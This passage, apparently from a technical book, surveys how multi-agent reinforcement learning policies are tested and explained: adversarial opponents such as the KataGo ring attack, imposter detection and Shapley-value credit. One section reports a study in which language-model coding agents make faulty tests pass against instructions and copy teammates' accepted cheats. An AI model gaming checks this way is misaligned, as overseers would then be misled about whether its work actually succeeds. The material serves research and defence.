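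*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes the test procedure. The agents under test, called the *focal population*, already know the physical environment, but the scenario puts them in a new social situation where they may meet both familiar and unfamiliar individuals. Like the staged corridor meeting, this is a controlled experiment. A poor result is unlikely to come from an unfamiliar map, so the analyst can look for its cause in how the agents deal with the others.

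The result still depends on which bots the researchers chose. Eighty-five scenarios cover far more kinds of partners and opponents than a cross-play matrix, but a real partner may behave like none of the bots. The 2021 paper proposes adding newer agents to the scenarios as training methods improve, but this would make scores from different years hard to compare.

Recent results vary widely between tasks. In the 2026 studies described earlier, MAPPO agents in Overcooked lost most of their return with new partners, while driving agents lost very little. Forkel and colleagues found in 2025 that cross-play scores can also depend on a training setting that encourages agents to vary their actions (cited in Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*).

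Wolski and colleagues themselves asked whether changing only the random seed makes the test too easy, because independent developers would write their own programs even if they had agreed to use Other-Play. The researchers therefore made 22 versions of an Other-Play program for a cooperative game called Yokai, changing details such as the type of network and the learning rate schedule. They trained each version eight times, producing 176 policies, and discarded 11 versions that did poorly in self-play.

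Agents from different runs of the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. This is encouraging for researchers who have the resources for only one version. However, all the partners used Other-Play, and one research group wrote all the variations, so the study does not show that Other-Play agents would cooperate well with people or with agents that learned by another method.

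It also shows how a few weak runs can distort a matrix. In one version, three of the eight policies were noticeably worse than the rest. If every policy plays every other, those three take part in 18 of the 28 pairings. Wolski and colleagues avoided this distortion by using each policy in only one pairing per version when they estimated the averages and their uncertainty.

### Opponents trained to make a policy fail

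All these partners were trying to do well at the game. An analyst can also train an agent, called an *adversarial policy*, to make a particular policy fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated contests between two robots. The policy under attack, or *victim*, stayed frozen, and the attacker could see its actions in any situation but not the signals inside its network.

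Freezing the victim makes training the attacker much easier, because the attacker can then use an ordinary single-agent algorithm with a reward for winning. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores and less than 3% as many time steps as training the victim.

In one contest, a human-shaped runner had to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker, trained by self-play, stopped the runner in 47% of games, and the adversarial blocker stopped it in 86%. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in a contorted position throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

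To find out why, Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy but replaced its observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games. The attack therefore worked by changing what the runner saw, not by physically obstructing it. Strange behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

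The attack was less reliable in a sumo contest, where the attacker lost if it fell over. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring and won 88% of games against one victim, but only 62% and 45% against two others, where the best normal opponents did better.

Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new blockers against the retrained runners. The new blockers switched to tripping the runners up and won at least as often as the original had.

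### The attacks on KataGo

The robots in these contests were not especially skilled. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a stronger policy would be safer, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program improves on these suggestions by searching through possible continuations. Its strength depends largely on how many positions it examines per move, measured in *visits*.

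The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. During games it could only place stones or pass. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the patched program. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. This attack also works on the unpatched program, even with a great deal of search:

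| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs.

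Ordinary opponents rarely created the positions that exposed KataGo's flaw, so its strong results against them hid it. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and this training doesn't penalise a misjudgement that the opponent can't exploit. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness. Even in games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

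Search can also hide faults in the network. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) found such faults in AlphaZero, a program with a similar design. An analyst who wants to understand the network should therefore test it both with and without search.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the ring attack without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people used the pattern against four more Go programs. The trained attacker did much worse against programs other than KataGo, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

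People read the recordings, described a weakness in words and used the description to produce the predicted failure, including in programs the attacker had not trained against. This strongly supports their explanation of the policy's behaviour, and few of the summaries and rules extracted from other policies have passed such a demanding test.

### Defences that work against yesterday's attack

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then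 trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (version of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used variations on the ring. The variations look much alike to a person and are no harder to defend against, but the programs had not learned the general idea. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version of KataGo.

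The defences did help. The original attacker never beat the KataGo version trained on ring positions, and after nine rounds the defended program usually beat all the earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. An engineer who tested a redesign only against the opponents that had beaten the old version would therefore get an excellent result but learn little about how the redesign would do against a new attacker.

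Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer networks in one program. The existing ring attacker beat a purely convolutional version in 70.4% of games and the combined version in 23.9%. Each version played 720 games, all starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The combined network recognises rings better, but the researchers did not train a new attacker, so a new one might still beat it often.

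Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the flaw, since changing the type of network did not remove it. However, Ju and colleagues trained the two programs compared here on games between strong human players, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games. Self-play is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although a weaker program might also lose such positions for other reasons.

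Training a new opponent for every redesign can take a lot of computing. The second KataGo attacker, for example, took about 14% as much computing to train as KataGo itself. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that is faster because it needs no training. It searches for a varied set of situations in which a policy does badly, but it does not learn how an opponent could bring them about.

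### Saboteurs in cooperative teams

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy that loses to a poor player has an obvious fault. Failure with a hostile teammate is harder to interpret. Gleave and colleagues point out that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task such as driving. If one warehouse robot blocks a corridor, no partner can get through. A useful test would compare the loss with how much of it a sensible partner could have avoided, for instance by taking another route.

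Cooperative agents may also need to recognise that a teammate is hostile. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), language-model agents discuss chess moves while an imposter among them follows an adversarial strategy developed by evolutionary search. The dataset contains 37,352 labelled examples for testing detectors. The paper argues that realistic, evolved attacks are needed to show where detectors fail. As with KataGo, a detector that catches known imposters may miss one that has adapted to it.

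### How cheating spreads among language-model agents

A teammate can also cause harm unintentionally. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial language models, with the designs and main analyses fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem. In nearly all the experiments, one of the code's tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

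Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 whose members could read a shared file. The file contained the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and showed whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a cheat the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison does not prove that the example caused the cheating, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat too. In later experiments, Vaid planted cheats in the file and varied the details. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

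The main model's starting cheating rate of 44% probably reflects a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

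For the largest test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over five rounds and could see the previous submissions of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they warned that the test was faulty, the rate reached 12%.

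The 44% and 2% rates come from agents that ended up with different neighbours, so the small-team experiments with planted cheats are better evidence of cause. All the network agents also used the same model, as did those in the first 14 experiments. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Even so, the study reveals a risk that tests of single agents would miss. If 16 agents each cheat independently with probability 7%, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. If an automatic check accepts that cheat and the other agents can see it, 7% is no longer a useful estimate of their chance of cheating. Developers therefore need to test agents that can see their teammates' work, including bad work that has passed a check.

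### Whether trained attackers are realistic

One objection to adversarial testing is that nobody will spend weeks training an opponent to confuse a warehouse robot. This is a reasonable argument against using the attacker's win rate to predict failures in a closed warehouse, where outsiders can neither run copies of the policy nor control a robot. The failure rate depends on how often each situation occurs, and an attacker deliberately creates the situations in which the policy fails. KataGo's years of public use suggest that ordinary opponents rarely created a ring of stones it would misjudge.

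The objection is much weaker when people can obtain the policy or a similar one. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a policy and then freeze it, which gives an attacker a fixed target. The attacker may not need access to the policy. Once Wang and colleagues had published the ring attack, people could use it against programs whose networks they had never seen, so a rare situation could quickly become common.

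A trained attacker can also reveal a fault that would matter even if nobody attacked. The runner that fell over at the sight of a contorted body might also fall over after another robot had an accident. Engineers could test this by placing a fallen robot in its path in various positions. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. However, agents also cheated on their own in 33% of cases in the first round of the team experiment, so a planted cheat is a realistic test condition.

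An attacker's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because a different attacker may still win. Tseng and colleagues trained one attacker against the nine-round defence for 1,401 GPU days, and it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. A different attacker won 42% against the same program at 65,536 visits, even though the extra visits should have made the program harder to beat. Engineers who had trained only the first attacker could easily have concluded that the defence worked.

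## Which observations and messages drive an action

Gleave and colleagues showed that the runner fell because of what it observed of the blocker, but in that case the input to test was obvious. Other policies have hundreds of inputs, sometimes including messages from teammates, so analysts often begin with an *attribution method*, which scores each input by its contribution to an action. The scores narrow down which inputs to test, but they are easy to overinterpret.

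### How saliency and SHAP score an input

*Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The simplest kind uses a gradient:

score of input *i* = |∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ|

Here f(x) is the network's output for one action, given the inputs x. The gradient measures how quickly this output changes when xᵢ changes slightly, so it can miss important inputs. If a robot is certain to brake for an obstacle at either 2 or 1.9 metres, the gradient for distance is about zero, even though the robot would not have braked on an empty floor. Other saliency methods make larger changes to the input, such as blurring part of the image or painting over an object.

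SHAP, which Mi and colleagues applied to their simulated prey, measures the average effect of revealing an input. It starts from the policy's average output with every input hidden and reveals the inputs one at a time. An input's score is the change in output when it appears, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

C is the set of inputs already revealed, and v(C) is the expected output given only those inputs. The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Exact scores require v(C) for every possible set of inputs, and 20 inputs form more than a million sets. *BXRL* (2026) gives about 20 inputs as the limit for one exact method, so analysts have to approximate the scores for policies with more inputs.

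### Credit for an input the policy ignores

To calculate v(C), the analyst must choose values for the hidden inputs. The *conditional* version uses values that occurred together with the revealed ones, as in the walled-arena example. The *marginal* version draws values from all the recordings, regardless of the revealed inputs.

Suppose a corridor robot pulls aside whenever the other robot is loaded, regardless of which direction the other robot comes from. In the recordings, half of the robots it met were loaded and came from the east, and the rest were empty and came from the west, so its average probability of pulling aside was 0.5. It now meets a loaded robot from the east and pulls aside with probability 1, so SHAP has an increase of 0.5 to divide between load and direction.

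| | Conditional version | Marginal version |
|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing revealed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only load revealed | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only direction revealed | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with both revealed | 1 | 1 |
| Score for load | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Score for direction | 0.25 | 0 |

In the conditional version, load can be inferred from direction, so whichever input is added first raises the output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each input therefore averages 0.25 over the two orders, which gives direction half the credit even though the policy never uses it.

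Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an abstract version of this example to argue for marginal scores, which correspond to setting an input by hand. The drawback is that these scores depend partly on how the network responds to off-distribution input combinations, such as a loaded robot from the west.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right version depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to predict the robot can use either load or direction as long as the two keep occurring together, but an engineer who wants to change when the robot yields needs to know which of the two the policy uses.

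Even marginal scores may not answer the engineer's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. For example, suppose a robot's only input is its distance from another robot, and it pulls aside with probability 0.9 at three metres and 0.5 on average. The score for distance at three metres is 0.4, whether the probability at two metres is 1 or 0. Running the network with a distance of two metres would show which it is. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise find that once the analyst has defined the question, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than complex attribution methods.

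The analyst also has to decide which output to explain. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* gives the example of a vehicle that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the direction on the sign makes the vehicle turn right, but the left-hand route is equally long, so the sign doesn't affect how far the vehicle travels. The distance on the sign doesn't affect the turn, but it helps an observer predict how long the trip will be. Scores calculated from a critic explain predictions of this kind, not actions.

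### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents that play Atari games. It found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

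Atrey and colleagues turned three typical interpretations of saliency maps into testable claims. They reasoned that if an agent has learned to recognise an object, the object should remain salient when it moves. They then changed the game's state and generated new maps using three saliency methods. Unlike blurring pixels, changing the state produces an image that the game could render.

The first claim was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The maps highlighted a tunnel through the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. The tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

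The other two claims were about Amidar, in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the maps hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how much harm each change would do. Some of the harm may have come from showing the agent scores it had never seen.

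Measurements from 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency. These results don't support the impression that nearby enemies were more salient because the agent had learned to watch for them.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their experiments cover only two games and one training algorithm. They also mostly measure changes in saliency, not in the agent's choices, so the Amidar agent may still avoid nearby enemies even though the maps don't highlight them more than distant ones. To find out, an analyst would have to move an enemy and record which way the agent goes.

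Later researchers have made saliency maps more systematic. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks saliency throughout training and describes an earlier study in which agents' maps came to resemble human gaze as their play improved. This resemblance can be measured, but an agent could depend on the same part of the screen as a person and use it differently.

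*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua, 2025) applies attribution to teams in StarCraft. It tracks influential inputs and actions over time and identifies patterns such as fleeing, grouping and concentrating fire on one enemy. These interpretations are plausible, but plausible interpretations can be wrong, as with the tunnel in Breakout. One way to test the claim about concentrated fire is to change which enemy one agent is attacking and see whether its teammates switch too.

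### Messages that nobody acts on

An agent's messages can be clearly related to its own actions without affecting any other agent. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two requirements for communication. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. *Positive listening* means that the receiver behaves differently because of the message.

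They tested whether signalling implies listening in a simple game. Two agents saw a table of payoffs for each of them, exchanged messages and then chose their actions at the same time. In the smallest version, each agent had two actions and four possible messages, and the payoffs changed randomly every round. The researchers measured signalling by *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

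I = Σ p(a, m) × log [p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m))]

Speaker consistency is a sum over all combinations of actions and messages, and is zero if the message gives no information about the action. After training, it was about 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages, so one agent was clearly signalling what it was about to do.

Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents, replacing each message with a random one before delivery so that neither agent's messages could influence the other. Speaker consistency was again about 0.20, and the agents earned about the same reward as before. The signals must therefore have developed for some reason other than being useful.

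The cause was the design of the network, whose action and message outputs shared the same earlier layers. Those layers learned to separate situations by the action they called for, so even a message output with untrained weights tended to produce different messages before different actions, and speaker consistency was still 0.17. It fell to 0.03 when the researchers used separate networks for actions and messages. The receiver also had little to gain from the messages. Both agents could see the payoffs, and a classifier predicted the other agent's action about as well without the message as with it.

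To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication*. The analyst takes one game, keeps the receiver's observation fixed and gives the receiver each possible message in turn. The formula is the same as for speaker consistency, except that *a* is the receiver's action and the analyst calculates the value separately for each game before averaging. In their published results, the minimum for four messages is 1.386 rather than zero, so influence is measured by how far a value exceeds 1.386. The average was 1.408, and the value was within 2% of the minimum in 89% of games, which means that changing the message almost never changed the action.

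It is important to calculate the measure separately for each game. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always chooses the best reply. The best reply to the same announcement is one action under some payoffs and the opposite action under others. If the analyst pools all the games, each reply follows each message equally often, so the mutual information is zero even though the receiver relies on every message.

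Pooled measures can also indicate coordination where there is none. Grupen trained three pursuers to catch a faster evader and used a pooled measure to see whether they responded to each other's movements. The measure reached 0.375 bits per time step for the trained pursuers and at most 0.15 for other strategies. But it also rose slightly at low speeds for pursuers that chased the evader and ignored their teammates, an effect Grupen calls "phantom coordination". Agents chasing the same target may move in related ways without reacting to each other. The same problem affects *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which measures listening by how well a classifier predicts an agent's actions from the messages it receives. If the sender and the receiver see the same prey, the messages could predict the receiver's actions even if it ignored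 them.

Lowe and colleagues warn that switching off the channel to test whether messages matter may give the receiver empty messages unlike those it saw in training. Substituting ordinary messages from other moments avoids this problem. However, their measure covers only the receiver's next action, so it would miss a message that a robot remembers and acts on a minute later.

### Overwriting a named concept

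An analyst can also build a policy so that its intermediate steps are open to experiments. Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, introduced *concept bottleneck policies*, which work in two stages. One part of the network estimates concepts that people have named, such as a teammate's position or whether it is holding soup. The other part chooses the action using only those estimates. Training minimises two losses together:

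L = L(reward) + λ × L(concepts)

The first loss is the usual one for reinforcement learning, and the second penalises wrong estimates. λ sets how much accurate estimates matter relative to reward, and it was 0.1 in the cooking experiments.

After training, the analyst can replace one estimate with another value, keep the rest of the network unchanged and measure how much the return falls. Grupen did this in a cooking game with enough equipment for two agents to work separately. In one team, one agent put tomatoes in the pot while the other fetched dishes and delivered the soup. Their return collapsed when everything they estimated about each other was overwritten. In another team, the agents cooked on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same change did not lower the return.

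Grupen then overwrote the concepts one at a time in teams that coordinated, and only the teammate's orientation mattered. The result was the same when the replacement values were orientations the agents had met before, so it wasn't caused by unusual values. When Grupen trained new teams without orientation as a concept, they came to depend on whether the teammate had soup. Agents that rely only on a teammate's orientation may work badly with a partner that turns at different times, which a designer could test.

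In a game of capture the flag, the method helped explain a sudden improvement by one team. One agent performed worse when Grupen overwrote its estimates of itself, its home flag and the attacking opponent, which suggested it was defending. Its teammate depended on both flags and all the other agents, which fits an attacker. Watching the games confirmed these roles.

A change that does no harm is harder to interpret. Grupen infers from it that the agents don't coordinate explicitly, meaning they don't use signals from each other. But they may still have learned complementary roles. In the pursuit game, some pursuers could not see their teammates, yet they coordinated by always approaching the evader from different sides. A policy may also have two concepts that can substitute for each other, in which case overwriting either one alone would have little effect.

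Concept interventions require the designer to choose the concepts in advance and supply their correct values during training, so they cannot be used on an ordinary network that is already trained. Grupen and colleagues report that concept-based policies performed as well as standard ones in their experiments, so a designer training a new network may lose little. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), correcting wrong concept estimates while the agents were running also recovered part of the performance lost in moving from simulation to real robots. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) extends the approach to agents that discover and share concepts, which could help when each agent sees only part of the environment.

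### Signals inside an ordinary network

If the policy has no named concepts, an analyst with access to its internals can look for them with a *probe*. Here the word means a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's internal signals, not a staged situation as before. Such a classifier can detect information that has not yet affected the agent's behaviour.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained agents with memory to play Overcooked with partners that were fast at some tasks and slow at others. The agents could choose which task their partner worked on. At the start of an episode, a classifier could not predict from an agent's memory how fast its partner was, but its accuracy rose as the agent gained experience with that partner. The classifier was much less accurate for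 agents that could not choose their partner's task.

The agents that could assign tasks also tended to give each partner the work that partner was faster at, which suggests that the agents used this information. The classifier's accuracy alone would not show this, because it also rose for agents that had trained with only one partner and so never needed to tell partners apart.

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) looks for groups by measuring the mutual information between the internal signals of each pair of agents. It tests the method on agents that earn rewards for making the same choice as others in their group. As with messages, high mutual information could come from similar inputs, so it would not prove that the agents influence each other.

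*Activation patching* goes further by changing the internal signals. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the method for robot policies. In the corridor, it would work as follows:

1. Run the policy on a meeting with a loaded robot, and save the signals in every layer.
2. Run it on a meeting with an empty robot, and note the probability of pulling aside.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the signals in one layer with those saved from the first.
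4. Measure how much the probability changes.

A large change means the replaced signals carry information that affects the decision. The test needs a separate run for each layer and position. For large networks, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends first estimating the effects with gradients, then checking the most promising ones with real replacements.

Two studies of single networks illustrate why this extra step is worthwhile, since classifiers alone could not have revealed the difference between them. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) used classifiers to find the positions of the ball and paddle inside a network that predicts what happens next in a video game. Shifting the corresponding signals changed the predictions, and larger shifts had larger effects. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) also used classifiers to find useful facts inside a network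 that solves puzzles, but removing the signals the classifiers relied on had little effect on the network's answers.

The two runs must differ only in load, so patching still requires a staged meeting. Patching can then show where the information is in the network, which would help an engineer edit the policy without retraining it.

Poupart and colleagues propose several uses of such methods for teams but do not test them. One is to decode learned messages by changing them and observing the effect. Another is *activation steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to a network's internal signals, for instance to make agents more cooperative or spread them across different goals. For now, the strongest evidence about teams comes from changing their observations, messages or named concepts.

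### Claims that need an intervention

Scores and classifiers can support claims about what information is present, provided the analyst checks them on new recordings. Claims about which information the agents use, or what they would do under other conditions, also need an experiment.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| An agent's messages indicate its next action | Speaker consistency on new games |
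| An agent's memory contains its partner's speed | A classifier that works with new partners |
| A robot yields because the other robot is loaded | Change the load and keep everything else the same |
| A receiver acts on its messages | Swap the message and keep the receiver's observation the same |
| A team relies on a teammate's orientation | Replace it with orientations from other moments |
| A particular layer carries the information used to yield | Patch that layer between meetings that differ only in load |
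| A team could manage without messages | Train teams with and without a channel and compare their returns |

As with the retrained prey, the last test gives little information about a team already in use. If an engineer wants to turn off the warehouse robots' radios without retraining the robots, the relevant test is to run the existing policies with exactly the input they would receive with the radios off.

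## Which agent caused a result or a failure

SHAP divides one policy's output among its inputs, and the same arithmetic can divide a team's return among its agents. Engineers might use these shares to find a robot that contributes little. They need other methods to find the robot whose mistake ruined a particular episode, because the robot that contributes most on average can also cause the worst failures.

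### Dividing a return among three robots

An agent's *Shapley value* is the average rise in the team's return when the agent joins, over every order in which the team could assemble. The SHAP formula gives this value if agents replace inputs and v(C) becomes the average return when only the members of the group C, or *coalition*, run their own policies.

Suppose three warehouse robots make 18 deliveries an hour. Robots A and B take shelves to the workstation. Robot C brings them shelves from the back of the warehouse but never makes a delivery. The table below gives invented figures for the deliveries per hour of every coalition, under each of three ways of replacing the robots outside it.

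| Robots running their own policies | Others stand still | Others move at random | Others follow an average policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| A and B | 10 | 7 | 16 |
| A and C | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| B and C | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| A, B and C | 18 | 18 | 18 |

This example uses the column in which the other robots stand still. C joins first in two of the six possible orders and adds no deliveries. It adds 6 when it joins after A alone, 2 when it joins after B alone, and 8 in each of the two orders in which it joins last. Its Shapley value is (0 + 0 + 6 + 2 + 8 + 8) / 6 = 4. The same calculation gives 9 for A and 5 for B, and the three values add up to the 18 deliveries.

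A simpler measure is the loss when one robot drops out of the full team, which is 12 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C. By this measure C matters more than B, although C has the lower Shapley value. C's work is useless unless another robot delivers the shelves, so the Shapley value splits that joint benefit between C and the robot it helps. The simpler measure counts the benefit twice, which is why the three losses add up to 26. It is still the better choice for an engineer who wants to know which breakdown would cause the largest loss today.

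### What takes the absent robot's place

The other two columns give different Shapley values for the same three policies:

| Substitute for an absent robot | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Moves at random | 8.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Follows an average policy | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In this example, robots that move at random get in the way and reduce the team's deliveries by up to three an hour. C now ranks above B, partly because C gets credit for not blocking the aisles. The average policy chooses each action as often as robots from many training runs do in the same situation. Three robots following the average policy would make 12 deliveries without A, B or C, so the values for A, B and C add up to only the remaining 6.

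Each substitute suits a different question. An agent that stands still resembles a broken-down robot, one that moves randomly resembles a robot with a faulty controller, and one that follows the average policy resembles a typical replacement. A report that C "contributes 4 deliveries" is therefore incomplete unless it names the substitute.

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, compared substitutes for an absent agent in trained teams. They estimated each agent's Shapley value by sampling random coalitions, running one episode with the agent and one without it, and averaging the difference in return. In their first task, three predators chased a faster prey. The estimates ranked the predators in the same order as their number of catches, and differed from exact Shapley values by 5% on average. When the researchers gave the predators speeds of 0.2,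 0.8 and 2.0, the fastest had the highest value and the slowest had a value close to zero.

In their second task, Harvest, six agents picked apples from trees that stop producing if all their apples are picked. Five agents had similar Shapley values, but the sixth's was close to zero. Recordings showed it wandering without picking anything and sometimes bumping into the edge of the map. Heuillet and colleagues then removed it from the game, and the team's return stayed at about 450. This is good evidence that the agent was superfluous, because the researchers tested the prediction on the same policies.

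The choice of substitute made a large difference in Harvest. Values calculated with agents that did nothing differed by 73.1 reward units on average from values calculated with agents that copied a randomly chosen teammate's actions. Values from copied and random actions differed by only 20.5. The researchers prefer substitutes that do nothing, because agents that move arbitrarily hit walls or kill trees, and the resulting penalties distort the values. But an idle agent can still block a corridor. Its teammates also have to work with a partner unlike any they trained with, so part of the measured loss may come from their poor response to it.

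These values are averages over many episodes, so they cannot explain an individual episode. They are also slow to calculate. With five agents and 1,000 samples, the Harvest estimates took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

### A cheaper score for each time step

The number of coalitions doubles with every extra agent. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, report that exact Shapley values took about two hours for a single time step with 20 agents. Their alternative, *agent importance*, needs only one extra copy of the simulator per agent:

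importance of agent *i* = (1/T) × Σ (rₜ − rₜ,₋ᵢ)

T is the number of time steps, and rₜ is the team's reward at step *t*. To find rₜ,₋ᵢ, the method copies the simulator at that step and carries out the same joint action, except that agent *i* does nothing.

Mahjoub and colleagues tested the score in the Multi-Robot Warehouse and in Level-Based Foraging, where agents of different strengths collect food and sometimes have to combine their strength to lift it. The score correlated strongly with the Shapley value and with each agent's own reward, which the agents could not see. When they fixed the strengths of three agents at 1, 2 and 3, the agents' scores were in the right order.

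Mahjoub and colleagues then used the score to study why the algorithm MAA2C did better at foraging than MAPPO, which usually has the advantage. They found that the agents trained with MAA2C had more equal scores, and they suggest that equal contributions help because each agent's strength changes from one episode to the next. The comparison comes from one training run per algorithm, so their explanation is a hypothesis worth testing on more runs.

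The formula also misses an action's later effects, because it compares rewards only at the step where the agent does nothing. Robot C never makes a delivery, so pausing it for one step hardly ever changes the reward at that step. Its agent importance would be about zero, even though the team loses 8 deliveries an hour without it. The score worked well in the Multi-Robot Warehouse, where each robot delivers the shelves it fetches. It is harder to interpret in a StarCraft-like battle from the same study, because the best strategy requires some soldiers to die early. They cannot earn rewards after that, so they can score low even if the team needed them.

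### Learning which agents can act at random

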